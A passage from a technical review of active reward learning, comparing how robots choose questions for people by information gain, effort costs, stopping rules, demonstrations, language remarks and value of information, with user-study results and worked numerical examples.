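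The participants also reported whether they could tell the options apart. Volume removal produced several questions whose options they could not tell apart, and information gain avoided this problem. The difference between the two methods was significant for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005), but not for the Fetch robot.

At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, each person saw two trajectories, each optimised for the reward function learned with one of the methods. People preferred the one from information gain in both tasks (p < 0.05). The comparison didn't include the Fetch robot because optimising its trajectories would have taken too much computation.

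This is good evidence that questions chosen by information gain are easier than those chosen by volume removal. But the user study didn't test randomly chosen questions, so it doesn't show that people find information gain's questions easier than random ones, and the simulations suggest that any such difference would be small.

### Later studies with people

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same 7-point statement with 25 participants, who taught a robot to carry objects over a table and to navigate streets. Two of the three methods chose questions by information gain, but from different candidates. One used random movements in randomised environments. The other, CRED, sampled several weight vectors from the posterior and computed a good trajectory for each, so that every option showed what some plausible user would want. It also searched for an environment, such as a layout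 of objects or road surfaces, in which these trajectories differed informatively. The third method based its trajectories on the average of the posterior, with some random exploration.

| Method | Median ease (1–7) | Median workload (lower is better) | Median correlation with the intended reward, table | Same, navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 6.0 | 1.83 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Information gain over random movements | 4.5 | 2.67 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
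| Average of the posterior | 5.0 | 2.33 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Two methods with the same selection criterion differ by 1.5 points in median ease, and the one that uses random movements has the lowest median of any method. The random movements did not have to reach the goal, and Tung and colleagues conclude that people found them harder to interpret. CRED changes both the trajectories and the environments, so the study can't show how much each change contributed to the higher ratings.

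In simulated navigation, random movements in randomised environments were competitive with CRED, because a simulated user can read the features of even a strange path perfectly. With real people, CRED was clearly more accurate. The comparison is not exact, since participants answered only six questions per task and the simulations ran for longer, but it suggests that testing with simulated users can hide how difficult a question is for people.

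Dennler and colleagues ran a study with 14 people and two physical robots, an arm that handed over objects and a small tabletop robot that expressed emotions through gestures. Participants ranked three behaviours at a time. One method chose the behaviours by information gain. Another, CMA-ES, sampled new behaviours around those the person had ranked highly. A third, CMA-ES-IG, sampled the same way, but then grouped the samples and showed the centre of each group so that the options would be easier to tell apart.

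On a scale from 0 to 8, average ease was 5.13 for information gain, 4.87 for CMA-ES and 5.50 for CMA-ES-IG. CMA-ES-IG was significantly easier than CMA-ES but not than information gain. This supports the idea that distinct options make the task easier.

Even so, participants ranked information gain last in overall preference. On a scale from 2 points for first place to 0 for last, it averaged 0.63, compared with 0.89 for CMA-ES and 1.48 for CMA-ES-IG. Yet it had given the most accurate estimates of the three in the researchers' simulated robot tasks. Dennler and colleagues argue that people want to see the robot improve, but choosing by information gain keeps presenting them with options that the current estimate rates equally. These options earn little reward even when the estimate is nearly right, so a person can find each question manageable and still feel that the robot isn't learning.

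The results of Merker and colleagues suggest the same thing. They chose all their questions by information gain, and a better prior made the learned rewards much more accurate but had no effect on workload (p = 0.985). Adding an explanation did make the questions easier. None of these studies compares how easy people find questions chosen by information gain with how easy they find random questions from the same pool, so the slight advantage in the 2019 simulations remains untested with people.

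### What the choice model leaves out

The choice model treats a question as easy when the gap in reward between the two trajectories is large. It has no term for how long the person must watch, how hard the motion is to follow, or how many features they must weigh. If the trajectories have large differences on two features that nearly cancel out, the total gap is small and the model correctly predicts a hard choice. But if many small differences add up to a large gap, the model predicts an easy choice, even though a person might have to puzzle over it.

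People may also judge behaviour by something the features don't measure. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short clips of robot behaviour, with each clip's total reward displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The displayed reward came from the task, not from the volunteers' own preferences, so these choices weren't necessarily careless. They show that a system without a feature for clumsiness could predict that a person will confidently choose one clip when the person would confidently choose the other.

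The way a question is presented can also change the answer. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), some participants shown the same pair of robot paths preferred one in virtual reality and the other on a flat screen. In these cases, the path they chose on the flat screen tended to be shorter and straighter. The researchers did not test this pattern for significance because they had not controlled how the paths in each pair differed. The standard choice model gives both versions of the question the same answer probabilities, so they also count as equally easy and equally informative when questions are scored by information gain.

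## How should a person's effort be priced, and when should the questions stop?

Because expected information gain ignores the time and effort that an answer takes, Bıyık and colleagues give every question Q a cost c(Q). Their system asks the question with the highest net value:

I(Q) − c(Q)

One suggestion is to base a question's cost on how long the person takes to answer, how many similar questions they have already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret.

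### A cost that favours differences in one feature

For their main experiment on costs they chose difficulty of interpretation, on the idea that people can more easily make sense of two trajectories that differ mainly in one feature. The cost is

c(Q) = ε − d₁ + d₂

where d₁ is the largest difference between the two trajectories on any feature, d₂ is the second largest, and ε is a constant.

In the coffee example, the clear trade-off has a difference of 4 on each of two features, so it costs ε. A pair that differs only in distance to the person, by 4, costs ε − 4. Both kinds of user would probably choose the path further from the person, so the second question has an expected gain of only 0.08 bits, compared with 0.53 for the trade-off. The second question's net value is still 3.55 higher.

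The weight of the cost relative to the information depends on how the features are scaled. Bıyık and colleagues scaled each feature to a variance of 1, so two random trajectories typically differ by about 1.4 on each feature, while a comparison can give at most one bit of information. The cost can therefore easily dominate the choice of question. It also penalises questions that reveal how much of one goal a user would give up for another. Bıyık and colleagues did not test with people whether the questions it favours are easier to interpret.

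### How many bits is a minute worth?

Information is measured in bits and effort in minutes, so subtracting one from the other requires an exchange rate. Suppose the trade-off question takes the person 30 seconds. If a minute costs half a bit, the net value is 0.53 − 0.25 = 0.28 and the system should ask. If a minute costs 1.2 bits, the net value is −0.07 and it should not. Probability theory can't settle the rate, because it depends on what the person's time is worth and on what the system will do with the answer. (Value of information, which measures the answer's benefit in reward, deals with the second part.)

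Bıyık and colleagues set the rate by tuning ε on 100 simulated users. For each user, they found the first point where the alignment between learned and true weights had stayed within a band of 0.02 for three questions in a row. They then computed the ε that would make the best question's net value zero at that point, and averaged it over the users. The resulting ε depends on when learning levels off in simulation and doesn't measure how much a real person minds another question.

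With this ε, the system stopped near the highest cumulative net value for 100 new simulated users in all four tasks. A constant cost per question, tuned the same way, gave similar results. This is a fairly weak test, since the measure of success includes the same ε that triggers the stop. No one has tested the rule with real users, either. In a separate user study from *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, several participants complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for the system to compute each question. A cost based only on answering time would omit this wait.

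### The "About Equal" answer

Instead of forcing a choice between two similar trajectories, Bıyık and colleagues let the person reply "About Equal". They extend the choice model with a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that the person can perceive:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

The formula for B swaps the two rewards, and "About Equal" gets the remaining probability, which equals (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B). At δ = 0, "About Equal" has zero probability and the model is the usual one. When A is better by exactly δ, the person picks A half the time. The table gives the probabilities for δ = 1, the value used in the experiments.

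| Reward gap | Picks the better option | Picks the worse option | "About Equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| 2.2 | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| 4.0 | 95% | 1% | 4% |

At a gap of 2.2, the chance of a wrong pick falls from 10% to 4%. The trade-off question's expected gain then rises from 0.53 to 0.58 bits, even though an "About Equal" answer doesn't help tell the two kinds of user apart in that example. The person picks a path 81% of the time, and 95% of those picks are right.

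The third answer, "About Equal," can also be informative, because it counts against any reward function that predicts a large difference in reward between the options. Bıyık and colleagues tested this by comparing a system that used these answers with one that discarded them. Using them improved learning in the driving, tossing and Fetch tasks, but made little difference in the abstract linear system.

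Real users will differ in their threshold δ. Another simulation drew each user's δ at random between 0 and 2, and the system had to learn it along with the weights. It learned more slowly than a system that knew δ, but still faster than one that forced users to choose. To save computation, it picked questions for their information about the weights and δ together, so some questions may have mainly helped it estimate δ.

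### The stopping rule

Bıyık and colleagues state that the system should stop if and only if the best available question has a negative net value. If the effort of answering is set at 0.1 bits for every question, the system in the coffee example asks the trade-off question, which is worth 0.53 bits, and then asks it again, because it is still worth 0.21 bits. If both answers agree, asking a third time would be worth only 0.03 bits, so the system stops. If the effort is set at 0.25 bits, the system stops after one answer.

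The proof has to show that when no single question is worth asking, no longer series is worth asking either. It goes as follows:

1. The total information from a series is the sum of what each answer adds to the earlier ones.
2. Because of diminishing returns, each later question gives no more information on average than it would give if the system asked it now.
3. The net value of the series is therefore at most the sum of the net values that its questions have now.
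4. The best question has a negative net value, so all of them do, and so does the sum.

Conversely, if the best question has a net value of zero or more, asking it does not lower the expected total, so there is no reason to stop.

The proof assumes that c(Q) is fixed. It also holds if c(Q) rises during the session, since that only lowers the value of continuing. It does not cover people who get faster with practice, because a question that isn't worth asking now might be worth asking later.

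### A series that is worth more than its questions

Step 2 holds only if the system fixes the later questions in advance. In practice, the system chooses its second question after it receives the first answer, and the earlier section on greedy selection showed that an answer can raise the value of a question. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* acknowledges that information gain is "only submodular, but not *adaptive* submodular", but repeats the stopping rule with the same proof.

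The rule fails in the following invented example, which is not from either paper. Let a and b be hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Question 1 reveals a. Question 2 reveals b if a = 0, and question 3 reveals b if a = 1. Otherwise, the answer to either of these two questions is always 0. Question 1 costs 1.01, and questions 2 and 3 cost 0.9 each.

| Plan | Expected information in bits | Cost | Net value |
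|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 alone | 1 | 1.01 | −0.01 |
| Question 2 or question 3 alone | 0.811 | 0.90 | −0.089 |
| Questions 1 and 2, fixed in advance | 1.5 | 1.91 | −0.41 |
| Questions 2 and 3, fixed in advance | 1.5 | 1.80 | −0.30 |
| All three | 2 | 2.81 | −0.81 |
| Question 1, then whichever of the others reveals b | 2 | 1.91 | +0.09 |

Each question on its own has a negative net value, so the rule stops at once. Every fixed list of questions also has a negative net value, as the proof implies. But once the system knows a, one of the other two questions gives one bit of information and the other gives none. A system that waits for the first answer can choose the informative question next, for a net gain of 0.09 bits.

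This case can arise with trajectory comparisons if the system considers only four kinds of user, each caring about one feature of the coffee scene. Question 1 offers a path that is much better on both distances but much worse on height and tilt. Question 2 offers a path that is better only on distance to the laptop, and question 3 a path that is better only on tilt. If the differences are large, each kind of user's answers are almost certain, and the numbers in the table barely change. This example needs hand-picked questions and costs. It does not show whether the case would arise with continuous weights, a pool of 500,000 pairs and realistic costs, or how much a system would lose by stopping early.

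One precaution would be to look two questions ahead before stopping. But for a pool of 500,000 comparisons, this means rescoring the whole pool under a million possible posteriors, one for each answer to each first question.

### What different questions cost in practice

Designers often guess how much effort a question takes, and they can be wrong. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) measured how long people took to give several types of feedback, counting one pairwise comparison as 1 unit. Setting bounds with sliders took about 3 units, compared with a theoretical estimate of 2. Ranking all the options took about 4, but ranking only some of them took about 5, probably because people first had to decide which ones to rank. Effort can also be physical. Merker and colleagues recorded an average physical demand of 3.8 for comparisons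 and 31.7 for demonstrations in which the person guides a robot arm by hand.

If a system has data on how long people take to answer, it can rank questions by bits per second instead of subtracting a penalty for effort. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Labels* for a task in which the system learns which words people consider positive and which negative. They timed crowdworkers on two question types, with usable data from 83 people for one and 63 for the other, and found that response time grew roughly linearly with the number of words shown. The table lists these response times, the number of answers their system needed to classify 75% of words correctly, and, in the last column, the product of the two.

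| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Pick the most positive or negative of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 |

Ranking needs by far the fewest answers, but picking one word takes slightly less of the person's time. The best number of words also changes when time is taken into account. For picking, three words gave the most bits per second, although ten gave more bits per question. For ranking, the rate kept rising up to ten words, the largest number considered. Choosing the question type and size by this rate cut the estimated learning time by more than 57% compared with well-chosen labels. The best choice was sensitive to the timings, and under an altered time model it was picking from two words. The learning runs used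 annotators simulated from existing human ratings, so the time saved is projected from measured times. Words are also much quicker to take in than robot trajectories.

Dividing a question's information gain by the time it takes can rank questions differently from subtracting a penalty for that time. Suppose one question gives 0.5 bits in 10 seconds and another gives 0.9 bits in 30 seconds. The shorter question gives more bits per second. But if the designer subtracts 0.01 bits for each second, the longer question scores higher, at 0.6 bits against 0.4. The ratio makes more sense under a fixed time budget, because the system can use the 20 seconds it saves to ask something else. Choosing a question by the ratio requires no exchange rate between seconds and bits, but the ratio alone doesn't determine when to stop. A designer who wants to stop when questions are no longer worthwhile has to set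 a minimum number of bits per second, which is the same exchange rate. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues avoid setting one by stopping when the remaining uncertainty falls below a chosen level, whatever the effort.

The units problem returns when a system can do something other than ask questions. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) considers a program that searches for good designs and can spend its budget on testing a design, asking for a comparison, or asking for an indifference adjustment, which is how much one property would have to change to make two designs equally good. An earlier experiment with 83 roofing professionals found that these adjustments take only about 15% more time and effort than comparisons, so the program should prefer them whenever they give over 15% more information. But *QUIVER* measures the value of questions in bits and the value of tests in expected utility, then divides each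 by the amount of budget it uses and compares the results as if they had the same unit.

On the hardest test problem, Burnat's program had an average final loss of 2.82 relative to the best design, compared with 3.77 to 3.90 for the alternatives. This is weak evidence that choosing by benefit per unit of cost helps, because there were only five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.4, and the decision-makers were simulated.

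### How long people take as a clue to what they want

The time a person takes is a cost, but it also carries information. People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options are close. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a model from psychology in which evidence for one option over the other builds up at a rate equal to the reward gap, with random noise pushing it up and down. The person chooses when the evidence reaches an upper or a lower threshold. The choice probabilities come out the same as in the usual exponential model, and the average decision time is

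E[T] = a · tanh(a · gap) / gap

where a is the height of the threshold. A more cautious person has a higher threshold, and so answers more slowly but more consistently. The table sets a to one half, which matches β = 1.

| Reward gap | Chance of picking the better option | Average decision time (tie = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.73 |
| 4.0 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
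| 8.0 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

When the gap grows from 4 to 8, the average decision time halves but the choices hardly change, so a system that uses only choices would need a great many answers to tell the two gaps apart. For near-ties, the time barely changes with the gap, so the system has to rely on the choices. Accordingly, *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* found that response times helped most for strong preferences and added little for weak ones. In simulations based on three real datasets, using response times led to fewer errors in identifying the person's favourite option. The system's budget was total time, not a number of questions, so slow answers used up more of it.

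In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) extend the idea to reward models trained on comparisons that were not actively selected. For linear rewards, they prove that the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if the system learns from choices alone, but only polynomially if it also uses response times. They design their training method so that small mistakes in predicting response times have little effect on the learned reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) also cites findings that response times often correlate with the reward gaps that models learn from choices alone.

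These results cover only the time spent deciding. The model adds a fixed period for taking in the question, and Sawarni and colleagues note that for text this period may depend on what the person has to read. With robot trajectories, people must watch both motions before deciding, and the clips may differ in length. A system would have to subtract the viewing time accurately to treat a slow answer as a sign of a near-tie.

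### Fatigue

Tiredness makes this harder, since a tired person may answer slowly even when their preference is strong. Each further question also takes more effort. Burnat simulates this growing effort by raising the cost of an indifference adjustment each time the program asks for one. At the steepest increase tested, 15% of the original cost per adjustment, the program asked 70 preference questions instead of 159 and spent more of its budget on testing designs. The average loss rose from 0 to 0.14.

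This simulation keeps answer quality constant, although Burnat points out that tired people may also answer more erratically. In the coffee example, if fatigue lowered β from 1 to 0.5, the trade-off question would give 0.19 bits instead of 0.53, before counting any extra effort. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also leave fatigue to future work, so effort was measured in people answering a few dozen questions, while the projected savings assume they would keep the same pace through hundreds.

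## When is a demonstration worth more than a comparison?

A comparison of two trajectories gives at most one bit of information, so a system that relies on comparisons has to ask for many. In a demonstration, the person produces a trajectory, for example by guiding the robot arm by hand from pick-up to put-down. One demonstration can replace many comparisons, but it takes more effort, and people often perform a motion badly even when they would easily recognise a good version of it.

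### A demonstration as a choice among all trajectories

The choice model needs only a small change to cover demonstrations. In a comparison, the person picks one of two trajectories. In a demonstration, they pick from every trajectory the robot could carry out:

P(ξ | w) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Σ exp(βR(ξ′))

Here ξ is the demonstrated trajectory and the sum is over all possible trajectories. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each w by this value, as it does after a comparison.

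A demonstration can be any trajectory in the pool, so with a pool of 30,000 it could in principle give 14.9 bits. In practice, the amount depends on how well people demonstrate. Suppose eight reward functions are equally likely and each has a different best trajectory. The person performs either the best trajectory for their own reward function or, by mistake, one of the other seven at random.

| Chance of performing the right trajectory | Expected gain in bits |
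|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 |
| 90% | 2.25 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.15 |

A comparison that splits the eight reward functions in half gives 0.53 bits of information if the person answers wrongly one time in ten. So in this example, a demonstration gives more information than a comparison if the person demonstrates correctly at least half the time.

Real demonstrations may fall short of that, both because robot arms are hard to steer and because people may not demonstrate the behavior they want from the robot. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* cites evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Practice would help with steering but wouldn't fix this mismatch, because a skilled driver can still demonstrate a style they wouldn't want as a passenger.

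The sum in the formula is also hard to compute, since it runs over all trajectories and differs for each w. The same paper leaves it out and multiplies the prior by exp(βR(ξ)) alone, which can distort the result. Suppose a person carries the cup past someone at a distance of 6 when most paths would keep it 10 away. Under the full formula, this is evidence against a high weight on distance to the person, but under the shortened one it is evidence for a high weight, because 6 is positive. Measuring each feature relative to its average over all trajectories removes most of this error when β is small.

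### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

DemPref uses demonstrations to set the prior, then refines it with comparison queries. A demonstration gives some information about every feature at once but leaves their relative weights uncertain, whereas a comparison can test one trade-off.

The paper also offers a proof that collecting the demonstration before the comparisons gives at least as much information as collecting it after them. The person gives the demonstration unprompted, so its content doesn't depend on what the system has already asked. In either order, the total information is what the demonstration gives by itself plus what the comparisons add to it. A system that already has the demonstration can aim its comparisons at whatever is still uncertain, so they add at least as much as comparisons chosen without it.

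This argument is sound for a single comparison. For a series, the proof assumes that greedy selection after the demonstration does at least as well as the series chosen without the demonstration, which isn't guaranteed.

In simulations with 100 reward functions on each of four tasks, the system received one demonstration either before or after 15 comparisons. Starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better. Leaving it out was much worse, especially when the system had asked few comparison questions.

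Another simulation shows how many comparisons one demonstration can replace. The table gives the number of comparisons needed to reach the same alignment with the true weights.

| Task | With one demonstration | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Fetch robot reaching | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration saved 10 to 25 comparisons. This probably overstates its value, because a planner that knew the true reward produced the demonstrations, and the system chose its comparisons by volume removal, which wastes some questions on near-ties. Three demonstrations were better than one for the spacecraft and, early on, for driving, but worse than one for the Fetch robot. The researchers attributed the Fetch result to lower-quality demonstrations, which concentrated the prior in the wrong place.

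Fifteen people then trained a physical Fetch robot twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, again chosen by volume removal. The researchers had picked these numbers so that a simulated user would teach the reward about equally well either way. But the real participants judged that the robot accomplished the task better after the mixed training, and more of them would choose that method again (p < 0.05 for both). Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. The reward learned from demonstrations alone often put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that the robot never reached for the goal.

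This suggests that real demonstrations carry less information than simulated ones. Participants did not find the mixed method easier to use (p = 0.297), partly because they had to wait for each question.

### Choosing where to ask for a demonstration

The result on order applies to demonstrations that the person volunteers. A system can also request a demonstration in a particular situation. The best order may then depend on how informative each kind of question is and how much time or effort it takes to answer. The DemPref researchers leave this open.

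Inverse reinforcement learning means learning a reward function from someone's behaviour. In the active version, the system chooses the situations in which it observes that behaviour. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had the system name a state and ask which action the person would take there. The system can be uncertain about the reward and still learn nothing from asking about a particular state. If only one action is possible there, for example, every reward function predicts that action.

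Their system therefore looks for states where the inferred policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action, is most uncertain:

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior and compute the policy for each.
2. For each action in a state, sort the sampled probabilities into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2.
3. Compute the entropy of the resulting histogram, and average over the actions.
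4. Ask about the state with the highest average.

The histogram measures disagreement between reward functions. If they all give an action a probability of 0.5, the values fall in one bin and the entropy is correctly zero. But the measure ignores how far apart the bins are. With ten bins, a state where half the reward functions give 0.9 and half give 0.1 has an entropy of one bit, and so does a state where they give 0.55 and 0.45. The expected information gain is 0.53 bits in the first state and 0.007 bits in the second, the same as for the trade-off and the near-tie in the coffee example.

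Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose queries by how much reward a mistake could lose. For each sampled reward function, their system computes how much reward its current best policy would lose from a given state compared with the best possible policy. It then asks about the state where a high percentile of these losses, such as the 95th, is largest. It stops when that percentile is below a chosen limit in every state, so the designer sets the limit in units of reward rather than bits.

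A small grid of coloured cells illustrates the difference. After one question near a blue cell, a robot using the method of Lopes and colleagues asks about another state next to blue. The robot has to cross blue from all of those states, so knowing blue's reward would not change its route. With the risk-based method, the robot asks about yellow, which it can avoid. The risk-based method also reduced the loss faster in larger simulated grids with 48 features.

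Brown and colleagues also tried requests in which the person watches a trajectory and marks its good and bad parts. With these requests, a method based on information gain learned more per question than the risk-based method, but it took about 866 seconds to choose each question, compared with 0.01 seconds.

Later work has extended active queries to whole demonstrations. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) choose the starting state whose demonstration has the highest expected information gain. They compared this with an earlier rule that picks the start where the person's actions are hardest to predict. Their grid has a "jail" cell that nobody can leave, so every action there is equally good and the person acts at random. The earlier rule chose the jail every time, and the demonstrations gave no information about the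 reward. Like uncertainty sampling, it wrongly counts randomness in the person's behaviour as something to learn.

A whole demonstration was more informative than a single action. But demonstrations averaged 8.8 steps, and the same number of separately chosen actions was at least as informative as one demonstration. The better request therefore depends on how much effort each takes the person. For example, a person may find it easier to drive for a minute than to react to nine unrelated snapshots.

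*Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) analyses how many samples its method needs. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version of expected information gain to bound the number of imperfect demonstrations needed to learn a policy that is probably close to the best.

The system may also be able to choose the environment. Even unlimited demonstrations in a single environment can leave part of the reward undetermined. For instance, if the cup's path never comes near a person, no demonstration will show how much the user cares about distance to people. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through the available environments to get a rough estimate, then request demonstrations where the information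 gain is highest. They prove that, after the first phase, the worst loss over these environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments.

In a test with 100 random mazes, skipping the first phase and choosing by information gain from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. This was better than the theory suggests. The system often picked mazes with unreachable goals, because an expert who wanders aimlessly there reveals that the reachable cells are all equally good. The experts were simulated and followed the assumed model exactly. For experts who deviate from it, the proof adds an error proportional to how far they fall short of the best behaviour.

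### Saying what should change

A person can also watch one trajectory and say how to improve it. From the remark "Move farther from the stove", the system learns that a path farther from the stove would be better. The remark also suggests that this change matters more than others the person could have mentioned, such as moving faster. Because there are many possible remarks, a single one can provide more than one bit of information.

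Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, train two neural networks that represent trajectories and remarks as vectors in the same space. The vector for "move faster" should point from slower trajectories towards faster ones. To choose which trajectory to show, the system uses expected information gain, with the remark l as the answer. This requires a probability for each remark, and Hirota and colleagues assume

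P(l | w) = l·(φ* − φ) / Σ l′·(φ* − φ)

where φ is the vector of the trajectory shown, φ* is that of the person's ideal trajectory, and the sum runs over the possible remarks. A remark is more likely the better it points from one to the other. (Remarks that point the wrong way would get a negative value, so the formula gives valid probabilities only if the set excludes them.)

In two simulated tasks, the system learned faster from remarks than from comparisons, and faster still when it chose which trajectory to show. Hirota and colleagues then tested both steps on a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon without touching a pan.

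In the first test, ten people gave 20 remarks and 20 comparisons, all about randomly chosen trajectories. The behaviour learned from remarks got better ratings over the session (p < 0.05). A remark took 11.3% less time on average than a comparison, even with typing, because people watched one trajectory instead of two. Nine people found remarks time-efficient and one found comparisons time-efficient, but more people found comparisons convenient (eight, compared with six for remarks). Because the comparisons were random, the study doesn't show that remarks beat comparisons chosen by information gain. The system also had to be trained beforehand on 321 trajectories and about 500 sentences.

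In the second test, ten people gave remarks about trajectories chosen either at random or by information gain. Average survey scores were 8.3% higher with information gain, but the difference in ratings of the learned behaviour was not statistically significant. The pool had only 32 trajectories and each person saw 20 per method, so they must have seen many of the same ones under both methods. The evidence that active selection helps with remarks therefore comes mainly from the simulations.

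### Comparing different kinds of answer

Expected information gain can rank all these requests together because it measures, in bits, how much each is expected to reveal about the same reward function. For each kind of request, the system needs a model of how the person will respond, like the choice model for comparisons, and a penalty for the time and effort it takes. It then makes the request with the highest expected information gain after subtracting the penalty.

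The table continues the example with eight reward functions, using invented times and a time penalty of 0.01 bits per second. Each of the four possible remarks fits two of the reward functions. A person who doesn't make the remark that fits makes one of the other three at random.

| Request | Assumed reliability | Expected gain in bits | Seconds | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 90% | 0.53 | 15 | 0.38 |
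| Remark | 80% | 0.96 | 20 | 0.76 |
| Demonstration, skilled person | 90% | 2.25 | 90 | 1.35 |
| Demonstration, unskilled person | 50% | 0.60 | 90 | −0.30 |

The system should ask a skilled person for a demonstration and an unskilled one for a remark. (If it ranked requests by bits per second, it would choose the remark in both cases.)

The objection is that these gains are comparable only if the answer models are equally accurate. Suppose the system assumes that demonstrations are 90% reliable, but the person's are only 50% reliable. The system calculates an expected gain of 2.25 bits and requests a demonstration, which actually carries 0.60 bits. Because it updates as if the demonstration were 90% reliable, the probability it assigns to the true reward function rises from 12.5% to 90% half the time and falls to 1.4% the other half. The log probability of the true reward function drops by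 0.14 bits on average, so the system would have done better not to ask. Choosing the highest score adds to the problem, since it favours whichever kind of answer has the most overoptimistic model.

Researchers often set these models by hand. DemPref used β = 0.02 for demonstrations in most experiments and 0.2 in the test of order. For comparisons, it used the standard model with β = 1. In the coffee example, if someone demonstrates trajectory A, the shortened formula raises the probability of the people-first reward function from 0.5 to 0.51 at β = 0.02, to 0.61 at 0.2, and to 0.90 at 1. A calibration task with a known reward could set β separately for each kind of answer. Calibration would not correct for a person consistently demonstrating bolder driving than they want from the car, because β describes only how random their choices are.

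## Should the system learn the whole reward function or only what affects its choices?

Expected information gain scores an answer by how much it reveals about the reward function. But a robot only has to act well, and some of what it could learn about a person doesn't affect how it should act.

Suppose a delivery robot doesn't know whether its owner prefers red or blue, and both are equally likely. None of the robot's available actions involves colour. Asking about colour gives 1 bit of information but doesn't increase the expected reward.

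There is also a 10% chance that the cargo is fragile. The fast route loses 10 if the cargo is fragile and nothing otherwise, while the slow route always loses 0.5. Without asking, the robot takes the slow route, because its expected reward is −0.5 and the fast route's is −1. If the owner always answers correctly, the robot takes the slow route 10% of the time and the fast route otherwise, for an expected reward of −0.05. The answer therefore raises expected reward by 0.45, but it carries only 0.469 bits, so a system that ranks questions by bits asks about colour first.

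Value of information measures this improvement. For a question with answers a and a set of possible decisions d, it is

VOI = Σ P(a) max E[R(d) | a] − max E[R(d)]

where each maximum is over the decisions. The first term is the expected reward if the system hears the answer before it decides, and the second is the expected reward if it decides now. The table shows how the fragility question compares on the two measures as the chance of fragile cargo changes.

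| Chance that the cargo is fragile | Expected information in bits | Value of information in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.095 |
| 5% | 0.286 | 0.475 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.450 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.250 |

The question is most valuable at 5%, where the two routes are equally good on average and the robot is least sure which to take, even though the expected information gain is highest at 50%, where the answer is most uncertain.

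Wrong answers also affect the two measures differently. If the owner answers wrongly one time in ten, the question in the 10% case is still worth 0.31 in reward. If the owner is wrong four times in ten, the answer still provides about 0.01 bits of information, but the question adds no reward because the robot takes the slow route whatever the answer is.

### Choosing questions by their effect on a decision

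Researchers in preference elicitation, the study of how to find out what people want, chose questions by value of information well before anyone applied information gain to robot rewards. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) studies prenatal testing. Two tests can detect Down's syndrome during pregnancy, and both raise the risk of miscarriage. One is earlier and more accurate but raises that risk more. Whether a woman should have either test depends on how she feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, so one recommendation for all women over 35 doesn't suit everyone.

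Their system asks questions called standard gambles. The woman considers one outcome and says whether she would choose it for certain or take a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability s and the worst outcome otherwise. On a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, her answer shows whether she values the outcome above or below s. The system works as follows:

1. Start with a probability distribution over utility functions (the equivalent of reward functions), estimated from earlier patients.
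2. Find the strategy with the highest expected utility under the current distribution.
3. Estimate how much utility the woman would lose on average by following this strategy instead of the one that is best for her. Stop if the loss is below a chosen limit.
4. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information, update the distribution, and return to step 2.

The threshold s can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many questions to score. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, when the values of different outcomes are independent, the best s is always a point where two strategies have the same expected utility. With any other s, one of the answers would lead the system to choose the wrong strategy for some of the values it covers. The number of points with equal expected utility grows only in proportion to the size of the decision tree, so the system can check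 them all.

The system was tested on 51 utility functions from pregnant women, with the starting distribution for each test estimated from the other women's data. The model had 108 outcomes. With the looser of two stopping limits, the system asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and lost 0.01 to 0.04 in utility. With the tighter limit, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions and lost 0.001 to 0.015. It usually overestimated the remaining loss, so it tended to stop late.

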